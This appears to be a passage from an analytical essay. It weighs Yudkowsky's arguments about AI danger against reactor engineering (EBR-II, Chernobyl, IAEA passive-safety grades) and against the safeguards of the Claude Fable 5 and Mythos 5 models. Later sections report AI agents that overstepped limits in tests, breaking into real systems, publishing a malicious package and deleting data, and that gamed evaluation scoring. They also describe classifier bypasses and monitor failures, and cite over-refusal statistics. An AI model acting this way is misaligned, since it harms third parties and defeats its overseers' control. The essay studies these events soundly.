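Some of the improvement may come from memory. The Firefox and ExploitBench tests use flaws that programmers had already repaired. The training data for Opus 5 runs to May 2026, so it might include details of those flaws if any were online by then. Carlini and colleagues had the same worry about Mythos Preview, so they turned to finding previously unknown flaws. But memory can hardly explain the result on OSS-Fuzz, where the model had to find flaws in fully patched programs.

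Anthropic also ran most of the tests itself, and it has an interest in showing both that its new model is capable and that it is less dangerous than the model Anthropic restricts. The Institute's tests are a useful check because it chose them independently, and they confirm that Opus 5 has real attacking skill. However, they don't confirm the gap between the two models, which anyone arguing for selective training would need to rely on.

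A proper experiment would avoid most of these problems. A developer could train a model on general text, make two copies, and train both on the same programming tasks but only one on security tasks. Apart from chance variation, any difference in hacking skill would then come from the security tasks. The developer could also measure how much worse the copy trained without them was at ordinary programming. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on a leading model.

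### How much of this is one general ability?

Comparing two or three models can't show whether hacking skill follows general ability as a rule. Researchers can get further by comparing many models on many tests. The usual method gives each model m a single number g(m) for its general ability, chosen so that this number accounts for as much as possible of the variation in scores. The score of model m on test t is then

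s(m, t) = a(t) + b(t) × g(m) + r(m, t).

Here a(t) sets the average score on the test, b(t) is how strongly the test depends on general ability, and r(m, t) is the leftover. If inseparability is right, tests of dangerous skill should have a large b and small leftovers. If selective training works, models trained that way should have clearly negative leftovers on the dangerous tests and normal ones elsewhere. Opus 5's results on exploits look roughly like this, though we can't tell from a negative leftover alone what caused it.

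Ruan and colleagues used this kind of analysis in 2024 and found that a single number captured most of the variation in language models' scores on standard tests. In the same year, Ren and colleagues checked whether supposed safety tests really measured something else. They found that scores on WMDP, the questions about hazardous knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues later used, correlated strongly with general ability. Those models are long out of date, and answering questions about hacking is very different from carrying it out, but the results showed that dangerous knowledge had not been growing separately from other abilities.

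In 2025, Epoch AI studied newer models and again found one strong general factor, along with a weaker second factor that separated Anthropic's Claude models from the others. Claude models were better at long tasks with tools than their general ability would predict, and worse at mathematics and interpreting images. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to shape what a model is good at, because it means a developer's choices can have a lasting effect on the model's relative strengths.

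Epoch AI also asked why the general factor is so strong, which matters more for Yudkowsky's argument than the factor's exact size. Skills may generalise, so that practice at one task improves the others. Or developers may be working on everything at once. In a school where every pupil studies both French and geography, older pupils will be better at both, even if learning French does nothing for anyone's geography. Either cause could produce the same scores, but only generalisation supports inseparability. If developers are just working on everything at once, they could leave out a dangerous subject without making the model worse at anything else.

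Anthropic says it left hacking out of Opus 5's training, and the model's hacking scores rose anyway. The confounds make it hard to tell how much of the rise came from general skill, but some of it very likely did, particularly in finding flaws in fully updated programs.

### Whether the gap lasted

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and reports that it substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. So the more capable line of models kept its lead over Opus 5. But Mythos 5.1 is newer than Opus 5, so the comparison can't show whether a later model trained without hacking tasks would catch up.

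Mythos Preview appeared in April, and Opus 5, which anyone could use, appeared three and a half months later, in July. Opus 5 was better than Mythos Preview at finding some flaw in OSS-Fuzz and came most of the way to matching it on Firefox exploits. If withholding hacking training caused the remaining gap, it kept part of a dangerous skill out of public models for at least three and a half months. That delay helps a company that needs time to repair its software, but the next general improvement in models' programming ability could close the gap even if nobody decides to teach them hacking.

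## Nuclear reactors: what passive safety means in engineering

Anthropic left hacking tasks out of Opus 5's training, but the model learned much of the skill anyway. Once a model has a dangerous skill, its safety depends on what stops it from using that skill to do harm. Yudkowsky discusses what this would take in point 9 of the list on MIRI's website, where he compares AGIs doing something pivotal to nuclear cores, which "require actively maintained design properties to not go supercritical and melt down". People have run nuclear reactors since 1942, so we can check this description against a long record. Chernobyl fits it well, but the American reactor EBR-II fits it much less well, because in 1986 it lost its cooling at full power and shut down without anyone doing anything.

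### How a chain reaction grows

When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split, or fission, releasing heat and usually two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape from the core, some are absorbed by atoms that don't split, and some split more uranium. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of fissions in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. If k is 1, the reactor is critical and its power stays level. If k is above 1, the reactor is supercritical and its power grows. Operators change k mainly by moving control rods, which absorb neutrons, in and out of the core.

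Operators therefore make a reactor slightly supercritical for a while whenever they raise its power. The dangerous kind of growth begins only at a slightly higher k, although Yudkowsky's wording makes any supercriticality sound like the accident.

It begins there because some neutrons arrive late. More than 99% appear almost instantly when a nucleus splits. In ordinary uranium fuel, the remaining 0.65% or so come from the fragments of the nucleus, seconds or even a minute later. As long as k would be below 1 without these delayed neutrons, their delay limits how fast the reaction can grow.

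Engineers describe how far a reactor is from critical by its reactivity, ρ = (k − 1)/k. Let β be the delayed fraction, λ the rate at which the fragments release their neutrons, and Λ the average time from one generation of neutrons to the next. In the simplest model, n is the number of neutrons in the core and C is the number of fragments that have yet to release one:

dn/dt = ((ρ − β)/Λ)n + λC

dC/dt = (β/Λ)n − λC

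The first term in the upper equation is what the instant neutrons would do on their own. It is negative while ρ is less than β, so the number of neutrons would fall if no delayed ones arrived. In that case n adjusts so quickly that dn/dt is nearly zero compared with the other terms, which gives n in terms of C. Putting this into the lower equation shows that the power grows as e^(t/T), where the period T is

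T ≈ (β − ρ)/(λρ).

If β = 0.0065, λ = 0.08 per second, Λ = 0.0001 seconds and ρ = 0.001, then T = 0.0055/0.00008, or about 69 seconds. The power doubles roughly every 48 seconds, which gives an operator time to read a dial and push in a rod.

If ρ rises to 0.0075, just above β, the instant neutrons can sustain the growth on their own. Then T ≈ Λ/(ρ − β) = 0.0001/0.001 = 0.1 seconds, and the power would grow about 22,000-fold in one second. Raising k from 1.0010 in the previous case to only 1.0076 makes the power grow nearly 700 times as fast, too fast for any operator to react.

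The slow formula roughly fits the first reactor, Enrico Fermi's Chicago Pile-1, even though it treats all the delayed neutrons alike. In December 1942, Fermi raised k to 1.0006, which gives a doubling time of about 85 seconds under the formula. The radioactivity actually doubled every two minutes, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

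Whether a reactor explodes when k goes 0.65% beyond critical depends on how its core responds to its own heat. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that it does explode, which is too simple. Operators of some TRIGA reactors, a type of research reactor that many universities have, deliberately push ρ above β to produce a pulse of neutrons. The fuel heats up, which lowers the reactivity and ends the pulse within a small fraction of a second.

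### Heat after shutdown

A core can also melt after the chain reaction has stopped, because the fragments of split nuclei keep decaying and giving off heat, and nobody can switch this off. Just after shutdown, decay heat is about 6 or 7% of the reactor's full power, and a day later it is still around half a percent. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a percent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour.

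"Go supercritical and melt down" therefore combines two separate dangers. Control rods guard against a runaway chain reaction, but they don't remove decay heat, which requires cooling. Yudkowsky's claim about upkeep would be the same if he said that a core needs its reactivity kept below β and its heat carried away.

### The EBR-II tests

EBR-II was a power plant in Idaho that produced up to 62.5 megawatts of heat and about 20 megawatts of electricity. Sackett (1996) reports in *Operating and Test Experience with EBR-II, the IFR Prototype* that it had run for 30 years, longer than any other power plant cooled by liquid metal. The core sat in a large pool of molten sodium, which pumps circulated through the core.

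*Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes two tests on 3 April 1986 in which engineers from Argonne National Laboratory deliberately took away the EBR-II reactor's cooling.

In the first test, the engineers brought the reactor to full power and bypassed the systems that would normally shut it down when the coolant stops flowing. They then cut the power to the pumps, which took about 95 seconds to spin down. In the second test, they left the core's own pumps running but stopped the separate loop of sodium that carries heat from the pool to the steam plant. They also blocked the backup coolers from opening. In both tests, the chain reaction died away without any control rods going in or the operators doing anything, and the core was undamaged.

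The reactor shut down mainly because materials expand when they get hot. When the sodium slowed, it spent longer in the core and got hotter. The core's materials warmed and expanded, so more neutrons escaped and the reactivity fell below zero. The power dropped, and the temperatures soon came down. Some sodium kept moving through the core without the pumps, since hot sodium rises and cooler sodium takes its place.

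The second test is simple enough to check by hand. Engineers measure reactivity in "dollars", where one dollar equals β. Going from zero to full power heated EBR-II's core enough to reduce its reactivity by 0.30 dollars, so the core regained 0.30 dollars if its power fell back to zero. Each degree Celsius of warming in the sodium entering the core reduced reactivity by about 0.0072 dollars. The chain reaction stops when these effects cancel, which takes a rise of

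0.30/0.0072 ≈ 42 °C.

Planchon and colleagues report the same rise. (They also give the second figure as 0.0022 dollars per degree Celsius, but that doesn't match their own Fahrenheit figure or their result, so it looks like a conversion slip.)

For the first test, let P be the power and F the coolant flow, each as a fraction of its normal value. The ratio P/F determines how much the sodium warms up on its way through the core. At least 85% of the 0.30 dollars depended on this ratio, and the rest on P alone. If the incoming sodium stays at the same temperature, the reactivity settles at zero when

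0.85(P/F − 1) = 0.15(1 − P).

As P approaches zero, P/F approaches about 1.18, so the sodium's temperature rise is ultimately no more than about 18% above normal, even though the pumps have stopped. This result depended on the fuel, a metal alloy that conducts heat well. Planchon and colleagues expected a core with uranium oxide fuel, which conducts heat poorly, to perform much worse.

The tests showed that EBR-II was passively safe against a loss of cooling, but not against everything. A control rod withdrawn by mistake could easily have overpowered the feedback, so the engineers cut the power to the rods' motors. If the pumps had stopped suddenly at high power, a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods, would have been needed to keep the temperatures within limits. The engineers used the momentum of the pumps and their generators to slow the stop, and they armed an extra automatic scram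 in case something else failed. Argonne National Laboratory quotes Planchon as saying that the special systems for stopping the reactor weren't needed, because it "performed exactly as we predicted".

Idaho National Laboratory's *1986 Integral Fast Reactor Safety Demonstration* says that shutting down the pumps simulated the failures behind the meltdowns at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The comparison with Chernobyl is loose, because a power surge destroyed the reactor there, and the Idaho tests did not try to reproduce one.

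### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Chernobyl accident happened 23 days after the EBR-II tests, and it also began as a test of what happens when the pumps lose their normal power supply. According to course slides from Lewis-Clark State College, the backup generators took about a minute to start. The operators wanted to know whether a turbine that was slowing down could drive the pumps during that minute.

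Chernobyl's reactors used graphite to slow neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium, and water to carry the heat away. The water also absorbed some neutrons. Hackaday's *The Soviet RBMK Reactor* (2021) explains that when the water boiled, it absorbed fewer neutrons, while the graphite kept slowing them. At low power, where the operators ran the test, more heat therefore meant more reactivity. If α is the change in reactivity for each extra unit of power, α was negative at EBR-II and positive at Chernobyl that night.

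The operators had also withdrawn nearly all the control rods. They then pressed the button for emergency shutdown, the reactor's main safeguard. As the rods went back in, graphite sections below their absorbing part pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which raised the reactivity further for a few seconds. The power surged, and explosions wrecked the reactor.

According to Hackaday, people assumed that a well-trained crew would have no trouble running such a reactor. *Chernobyl Control Systems* (meanderingexile, 2026) quotes Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test, as saying that an operator had to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour while monitoring about 4,000 readings. Dyatlov had an obvious motive for blaming the design. But Valery Legasov, one of the expert investigators, also blamed neglect by the designers and scientific managers, in a passage reprinted by IChemE, a professional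 body for chemical engineers. Point 9 describes this reactor better than it describes the others.

When the earthquake struck in 2011, the control rods at Fukushima went in automatically and stopped the chain reactions in the three reactors that were running. The tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators. The operators couldn't keep the cooling going, and decay heat melted all three cores.

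One of the three had a cooling system that needed no pumps. Steam rose from the reactor to a tank of water, condensed, and flowed back down. However, the valves on the pipes were electrically controlled, and losing control power triggered a signal to close them. The designers chose this so that the valves would close if a pipe broke.

### Grades of passive safety

The IAEA recognises that "passive" covers a range of designs. Its 1991 document sorts passive safety features into four categories, from the most passive to the least:

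| Category | What the feature may rely on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | No signals, outside power, moving parts or moving fluid | The metal casing around the fuel |
| B | Fluid that moves by itself | Cooling by natural circulation |
| C | Moving parts that the system's own pressure or weight drives | A spring-loaded relief valve |
| D | An automatic signal and stored energy to start a process that is then passive | Control rods that drop into the core after a signal |

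The expansion of EBR-II's core would belong in category A because the agency doesn't count thermal expansion as a moving part. The natural flow of sodium would belong in B. The pumpless cooling system at Fukushima would rank no higher than D because it depended on its valves.

A higher category isn't always better. The IAEA says that people can deliberately interfere with passive features, and that active systems often allow more precise control in an accident. It also says that the term "fail-safe" is meaningful only for a stated kind of failure. For example, the valves at Fukushima were fail-safe if a pipe broke, but they were disastrous when the plant lost power.

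The agency comes close to Yudkowsky's view when it says that inherent safety, the complete absence of hazards, appears to be impossible for a power reactor of practical size. Any such reactor contains radioactive material that gives off heat, so its safety has to come from features that could fail.

The categories also show that "actively maintained design properties" is ambiguous. Someone has to keep a pump running, but metal fuel expands when heated without any intervention. AI has safeguards of both kinds. A classifier that screens requests, like those that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, works only while it is running. A harmless disposition, which designs such as Scientist AI are meant to have, needs no outside input once it is part of the model. That would make it passive in the agency's sense, although it could still be defective from the start, or further training could damage it.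 Point 9 is convincing about safeguards that must be kept running, but it needs a further argument to cover dispositions.

### Whether AI has an opposing feedback

EBR-II generated electricity for decades, and it was passively safe against the failures it went through in 1986. So the comparison with reactors can't prove that a useful and powerful system must lack passive safety. Yudkowsky has never claimed that a safe design is impossible in principle, but people who cite point 9 often treat the comparison as conclusive.

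The passive safety of a reactor does not show that an AI can be passively safe. EBR-II shut down because the heat that threatened its core also made the core expand, and the expansion reduced the heat. The engineers knew how strong this effect was and how quickly it would act. To make the same case for an AI, someone would have to identify what weakens the AI, or makes it less inclined to do harm, as it becomes more dangerous.

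Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that an AI acting in the real world would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems, which respond to what it does and "will constrain the AI through feedback". This argument has some merit. A company whose model starts stealing from customers will probably lose them and switch the model off.

But feedback also has to be fast enough. The core at EBR-II began to expand as soon as it warmed, whereas a government may take years to respond to a new danger. Similarly, Yudkowsky says at the start of his list that nothing by default makes events happen slowly enough for people to react easily. Feedback also has to be strong enough, and even at EBR-II a single control rod could have overpowered it.

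An AI might also predict the reaction and plan around it. Reason replies that markets and societies are too complex for even a superintelligence to predict accurately. That is probably true of next year's share prices, but an AI might need to predict only a few specific responses, just as a burglar needs to know only when the owners will be away.

AI could also have feedback like Chernobyl's. If AI systems can build smarter AI systems, each improvement makes the next one easier. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use the multiplication factor, k, to explain why this could matter. Adding a little uranium moves k smoothly from just below 1 to just above it, and a reaction that would have died out grows instead. They think AI will probably cross some threshold like this, but admit that nobody knows where it is.

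### The book's version of the comparison

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of Chernobyl at length. *IABIED Book Review*, an online post that sets out the book's arguments and its critics' replies, lists four "curses" that the book finds in both reactors and AI:

- events can happen too fast for people to react;
- there is a narrow margin between a system that works and one that runs out of control;
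- the process can amplify itself;
- complex systems behave in ways their builders didn't expect.

The first three are real for reactors, as the worked numbers show. Physicists can calculate that a reactor's narrow margin is about 0.65%, and they can explain why it exists. In AI, the margin would lie between a system that is a useful worker and one that sets off rapid self-improvement, and nobody has measured such a margin.

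Yudkowsky and Soares say that their conclusion does not require a threshold, only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. A sudden takeoff would mainly give people less time to act. The reactor arithmetic shows how a smooth increase can have a sudden effect, but the book's argument does not depend on it.

They draw a different lesson from Chicago Pile-1, a project that was alarmingly casual by modern standards. Fermi's team built the reactor under the stands of a university sports ground in the middle of a city, with no containment building, and one control rod was a wooden plank with a cadmium sheet nailed to it. James Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, is said to have turned white when he found out. But Fermi knew about delayed neutrons. He predicted which rod movement would make the radioactivity climb without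 levelling off, let it double every two minutes for 28 minutes, and shut the reactor down.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that understanding prevented a disaster, and that inspectors and rulebooks would have been little help to people who didn't know what was happening inside the pile. They concede that Fermi could have been wrong, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb later were. They also think that AI developers understand AI far less well than Fermi understood chain reactions.

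EBR-II fits this argument much better than it fits point 9. Argonne's engineers had been running tests on the reactor since 1974, and they could predict the core temperatures before they cut the power. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that a reactor can be built to slow down when it overheats, provided the builders know enough to arrange it. They can therefore accept the EBR-II results and reply that nobody has the equivalent knowledge of AI. This claim is more modest than point 9 because it depends on what researchers currently know and would weaken as they learned more.

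### Where the comparison breaks down

Some critics think neural networks are too unlike other machines for such comparisons to be useful. *IABIED Book Review* summarises one version of this objection. Swapping a rocket's fuel tank with one of its fins makes the rocket fail at once, but researchers can often swap neighbouring layers in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with little loss of performance. Larger networks also tend to be more robust, whereas a more complicated rocket has more ways to fail.

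That is a fair objection to the idea that AI must be fragile, but reactors also tolerate a good deal of damage. Before the 1986 tests, the EBR-II team kept a fuel assembly at high temperature until a pin failed, which released gas but did no harm. The problem at Chernobyl was that the core as a whole responded to heat in the wrong way, not that one part broke. A network that works well with its layers in the wrong order could still be robustly good at something its developers don't want.

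Other critics object to any argument by comparison. The essay *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, which the review quotes, complains that the book relies on stories and metaphors where it needs experiments. *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, concedes that most of Yudkowsky's arguments are "meta-level" and gives the comparison with reactors as an example. It also adds some direct evidence, such as a version of GPT-4o whose training pushed it towards flattering users, which violated OpenAI's own rules for its models.

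The critics are right that a comparison can't show how likely an AI disaster is, and the same caution applies to optimists who expect AI to turn out like earlier technologies. *IABIED Book Review* used the term "outside view", meaning a forecast based on similar cases, for treating AI as one more powerful technology like the internet, nuclear energy or biotechnology. A commenter objected that this was just choosing one analogy and calling it the outside view.

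Some of the differences make AI look harder to keep safe than a reactor. A capable AI with the wrong goals might try to get around its own safety features, which a reactor core can't do because it doesn't plan. Yudkowsky and Soares partly address this by also comparing AI to computer security, where engineers have to assume that an intelligent opponent is looking for flaws.

The most important difference may be how far people can trust small tests. The EBR-II team ran 19 tests of losing coolant flow without a scram, starting at less than 17% of full power, and compared the results with their predictions as they went. They also changed the flow by up to 30% and measured how the power responded, which proved a very reliable guide to what happened at full power. Testing a spacecraft is harder because, as Steven Adler points out in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, engineers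 can only approximate the conditions of a Mars landing until the craft enters the planet's atmosphere.

Yudkowsky thinks AI is even worse in this respect, because some problems won't appear until a system is already dangerous. His example is an AI that changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. A weak AI may not be able to do this, so testing it wouldn't reveal the problem. He accepts that researchers could try to produce such problems early, under safe conditions, but doubts that they would foresee all the important ones.

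*Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that the most plausible future risks already have precedents in existing systems, such as flattering users or finding ways to score well in training without doing the task. If that is right, developers can learn a lot from systems too weak to do serious harm, much as Argonne's engineers learned from a reactor at low power. But the engineers had good reason to trust their small tests, because their model of the physics covered the whole range and they had checked it at every step. AI developers can run small tests, but they don't yet have a comparable model for predicting which results will still hold in a much more capable system.

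## Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with its safeguards on and off

The engineers at EBR-II bypassed the reactor's safety systems to see what the core would do without them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic made a roughly similar comparison possible for AI by releasing one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had blocks on high-risk work in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those blocks lifted and was at first available only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic (2026) states in the system card that the two forms have the same weights, or trained parameters. So any extra safety in Fable 5 comes from what Anthropic has put around the model.

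### How the blocks work

The cyber safeguard has two stages. First, a very simple classifier called a probe monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. This activity consists of the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, and certain patterns in them tend to appear when the subject is harmful. Anthropic explained in an account of an earlier version that the probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes those numbers anyway. When the probe flags a conversation, a second classifier, itself a language model, examines it, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block. The probe can be oversensitive without annoying many users, since a false alarm usually only triggers the second check.

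If the system blocks a request, a weaker model usually answers it, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. At launch the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8. Let c(x) be 1 if the classifiers block request x, and 0 if they don't. Then:

- if c(x) = 0, Fable(x) = Mythos(x);
- if c(x) = 1, Fable(x) = Opus 4.8(x).

This works like the red-only driver with its colour check, except that a blue car gets a worse driver instead of staying parked. Fable 5's hacking skill is therefore locked, and the lock works well under ordinary testing. In Anthropic's run of the ExploitBench hacking test, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 would.

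The work needed to restore the skill depends on who is trying. Anthropic only has to leave the classifiers off. The UK AI Security Institute took a few hours to get answers to single hacking questions, and about two more days to get the model to carry out some steps of longer attacks. When Fable 5 launched, it still could not reliably get the model to complete a long attack. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8, which had very similar safeguards. They succeeded at two of the simpler tasks, and nobody found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks most or all of the blocked skills. Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

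Someone who stole the weights could use the model without having to bypass the classifiers. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unrestricted biology skills, for example by stealing the weights. Keeping the model safe therefore requires maintaining Anthropic's computer security as well as the classifiers.

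OpenAI similarly divided access to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Path to Astra* describes the model as OpenAI's first at the "Critical" level of cyber capability and says that only a small group of testers will get its full cyber skills. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI plans to relax the limits for more users through a programme called Daybreak.

### What the blocks cost

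Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes triggers that stopped real attackers, but attackers are probably a tiny share. Suppose one session in 10,000 comes from an attacker and the classifiers catch every attacker. If the classifiers flag 5% of sessions, they flag 500 in every 10,000, and 499 of those come from people who meant no harm.

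Many of these interruptions are deliberate. Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. An update on 7 August cut the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly for health and classroom questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers couldn't use Fable 5 for their work.

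Anthropic uses captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, as an example of why it is hard to separate harmful research from beneficial research. Captopril's developers started by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash, so a classifier that blocked everything about isolating venom toxins would have blocked their work too. MegaSyn had the same problem with its toxicity estimate.

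Experts also disagree about where to draw the line between safe and risky. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) had three security specialists rate how close each of a set of software demonstrations would bring an attacker to a working attack. Pairs of specialists agreed on which side of the line a demonstration fell only 82% of the time. The researchers then tested ten models. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything and completed about 60% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check.

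Anthropic also restricted help with building leading AI models, because it worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. At first, users couldn't see when this restriction applied. Fortune (2026) reported that after complaints, the company apologised, made the restriction visible and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

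On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both forms of the model. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, including those inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the researchers had entered the safety margin without reaching the skills that made the model dangerous. This is the company's own assessment, though it says government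 testers agreed that the safeguards were very strong.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. DW reported the order and its lifting, and Bove (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the change. According to DW, the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

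The episode shows both a weakness and an advantage of actively maintained safety. Someone found a gap in the safeguard within days. But unlike an open-weight model, this one ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off, so Anthropic could withdraw it, repair the safeguard and put it back.

### Test agents on the open internet

Developers usually switch the cyber classifiers off when they test how well a model can hack, because the classifiers would stop the test. The remaining protections are isolation, which keeps the model away from real computers, and the model's own disposition. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that isolation had failed.

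Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the evaluation involved about 1,200 agents. OpenAI had meant to isolate them, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation scored them. Stealing the answers seemed to be a lesser motive.

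Broad safeguards can also hinder defenders. Saebo and colleagues write that when Hugging Face tried to use leading AI agents in its defence against the attack, the agents refused, so it switched to open-weight models.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents across six runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January. It then searched roughly 481 million records of its models' work and found nothing else as severe.

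In all four incidents, the model had to break into a machine belonging to a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said it had no internet access, which was false. Anthropic published these details in September:

| Model | What it did | Known harm and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, where programmers get most Python software | 15 outside machines installed it, and the model used one security company's credentials to enter its database. PyPI removed the package within an hour |
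| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one | Copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Tried to enter several outside systems and got into one | Stopped when it realised that they were real |
| An early Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | No worse than the others, on a preliminary assessment |

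Anthropic believes all 15 machines belonged to security companies that install new packages in a protected setting to look for malware. If so, the Mythos 5 incident did little damage, but partly by luck, because the package was public.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during another test. The Institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a faulty connection can't explain this case.

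### What the models were trying to do

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that the internet they could see was a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September. Its researchers had shown other copies of Mythos 5 the results the model received during the incident, one at a time and without the context. The copies rated 79% of these results as likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions.

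Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue, and that they acted recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. The OpenAI agents did coordinate, but METR concluded that they too were preoccupied with the evaluation.

The researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with changes. Stronger hints that the targets were real made the model more likely to say so but barely changed what it did. When the researchers told it outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, it never went ahead with the upload by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

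They also tried reminding the model to leave alone any system that its task didn't name. If the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped 90% of the time. If it had taken three turns since the reminder, it stopped 40% of the time. Without a reminder, it never stopped. So the model had some tendency to respect limits, but its own recent activity could quickly override it.

Much of this evidence depends on other AI models grading the behaviour, and Anthropic was investigating its own product. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. Until METR reports its findings, outsiders have more reason to rely on the public record of what Mythos 5 did than on Anthropic's explanation of why.

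### How far the incidents support the upkeep claim

The incidents fit the claim that a dangerous model is safe only while something keeps it safe. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. It also ran Fable 5's classifiers over the records of the three incidents it announced in July, and they would have blocked all three. The model that attacked real companies in a test has the same weights as the public version, in which the classifiers would have stopped it.

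The Mythos 5 incident also shows why adding safeguards may help less than it appears to. If two safeguards each miss one attack in 100 and fail independently, both miss only one in 10,000. But if they fail for the same reason, they may miss nearly the same attacks. Anthropic has a monitor that reviews its models' work afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness. In a test on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because, like the model, it mistook the environment for a simulation. Newer monitors, which Anthropic built to stop escapes as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

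However, the harm was small compared with what such models could do. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Mythos 5 is very good at building exploits. In Anthropic's incidents, the models used that skill only on targets they believed were part of the exercise. One stopped when it recognised that its targets were real, but in most replays it carried on, so Anthropic thinks its restraint may have been luck. Even so, the models' training was probably part of what limited them when the classifiers were off and the isolation was broken.

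Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That low rate offers little reassurance because most of the evaluations had no internet connection, so the models in them couldn't attack anyone real. The published totals don't show how often a model misbehaves when it has the chance, which would be the useful figure.

### Whether a disposition is passive

Mythos 5 had good alignment scores before its release. Anthropic rated its behaviour about as good as Opus 4.8's and slightly worse than Mythos Preview's. In a broad test of harmful requests, Mythos 5 gave a harmless response 97.1% of the time without the release safeguards, and Fable 5 did so 96.9% of the time with them. The extra classifiers made no visible difference on these requests, so the refusals came almost entirely from training and required no action from an operator.

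Where governments or other AI companies use the model, Anthropic's risk assessment counts the model's probable lack of any tendency to undermine them as a moderate reason for confidence, and monitoring as a weak one.

Such a disposition would be passive in the IAEA's sense. If Yudkowsky's upkeep claim means that every useful AI always needs an operator or a running safeguard, a reliably harmless disposition would refute it, but reliability is the difficult part.

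A reactor core expands whenever it gets hot, and it has nothing to misjudge. A disposition not to hurt real people works only if the model recognises that the people are real. Let F be the case where the model treats some important part of its situation as fake. The chance of serious harm is then

P(harm) = P(F) × P(harm | F) + P(not F) × P(harm | not F).

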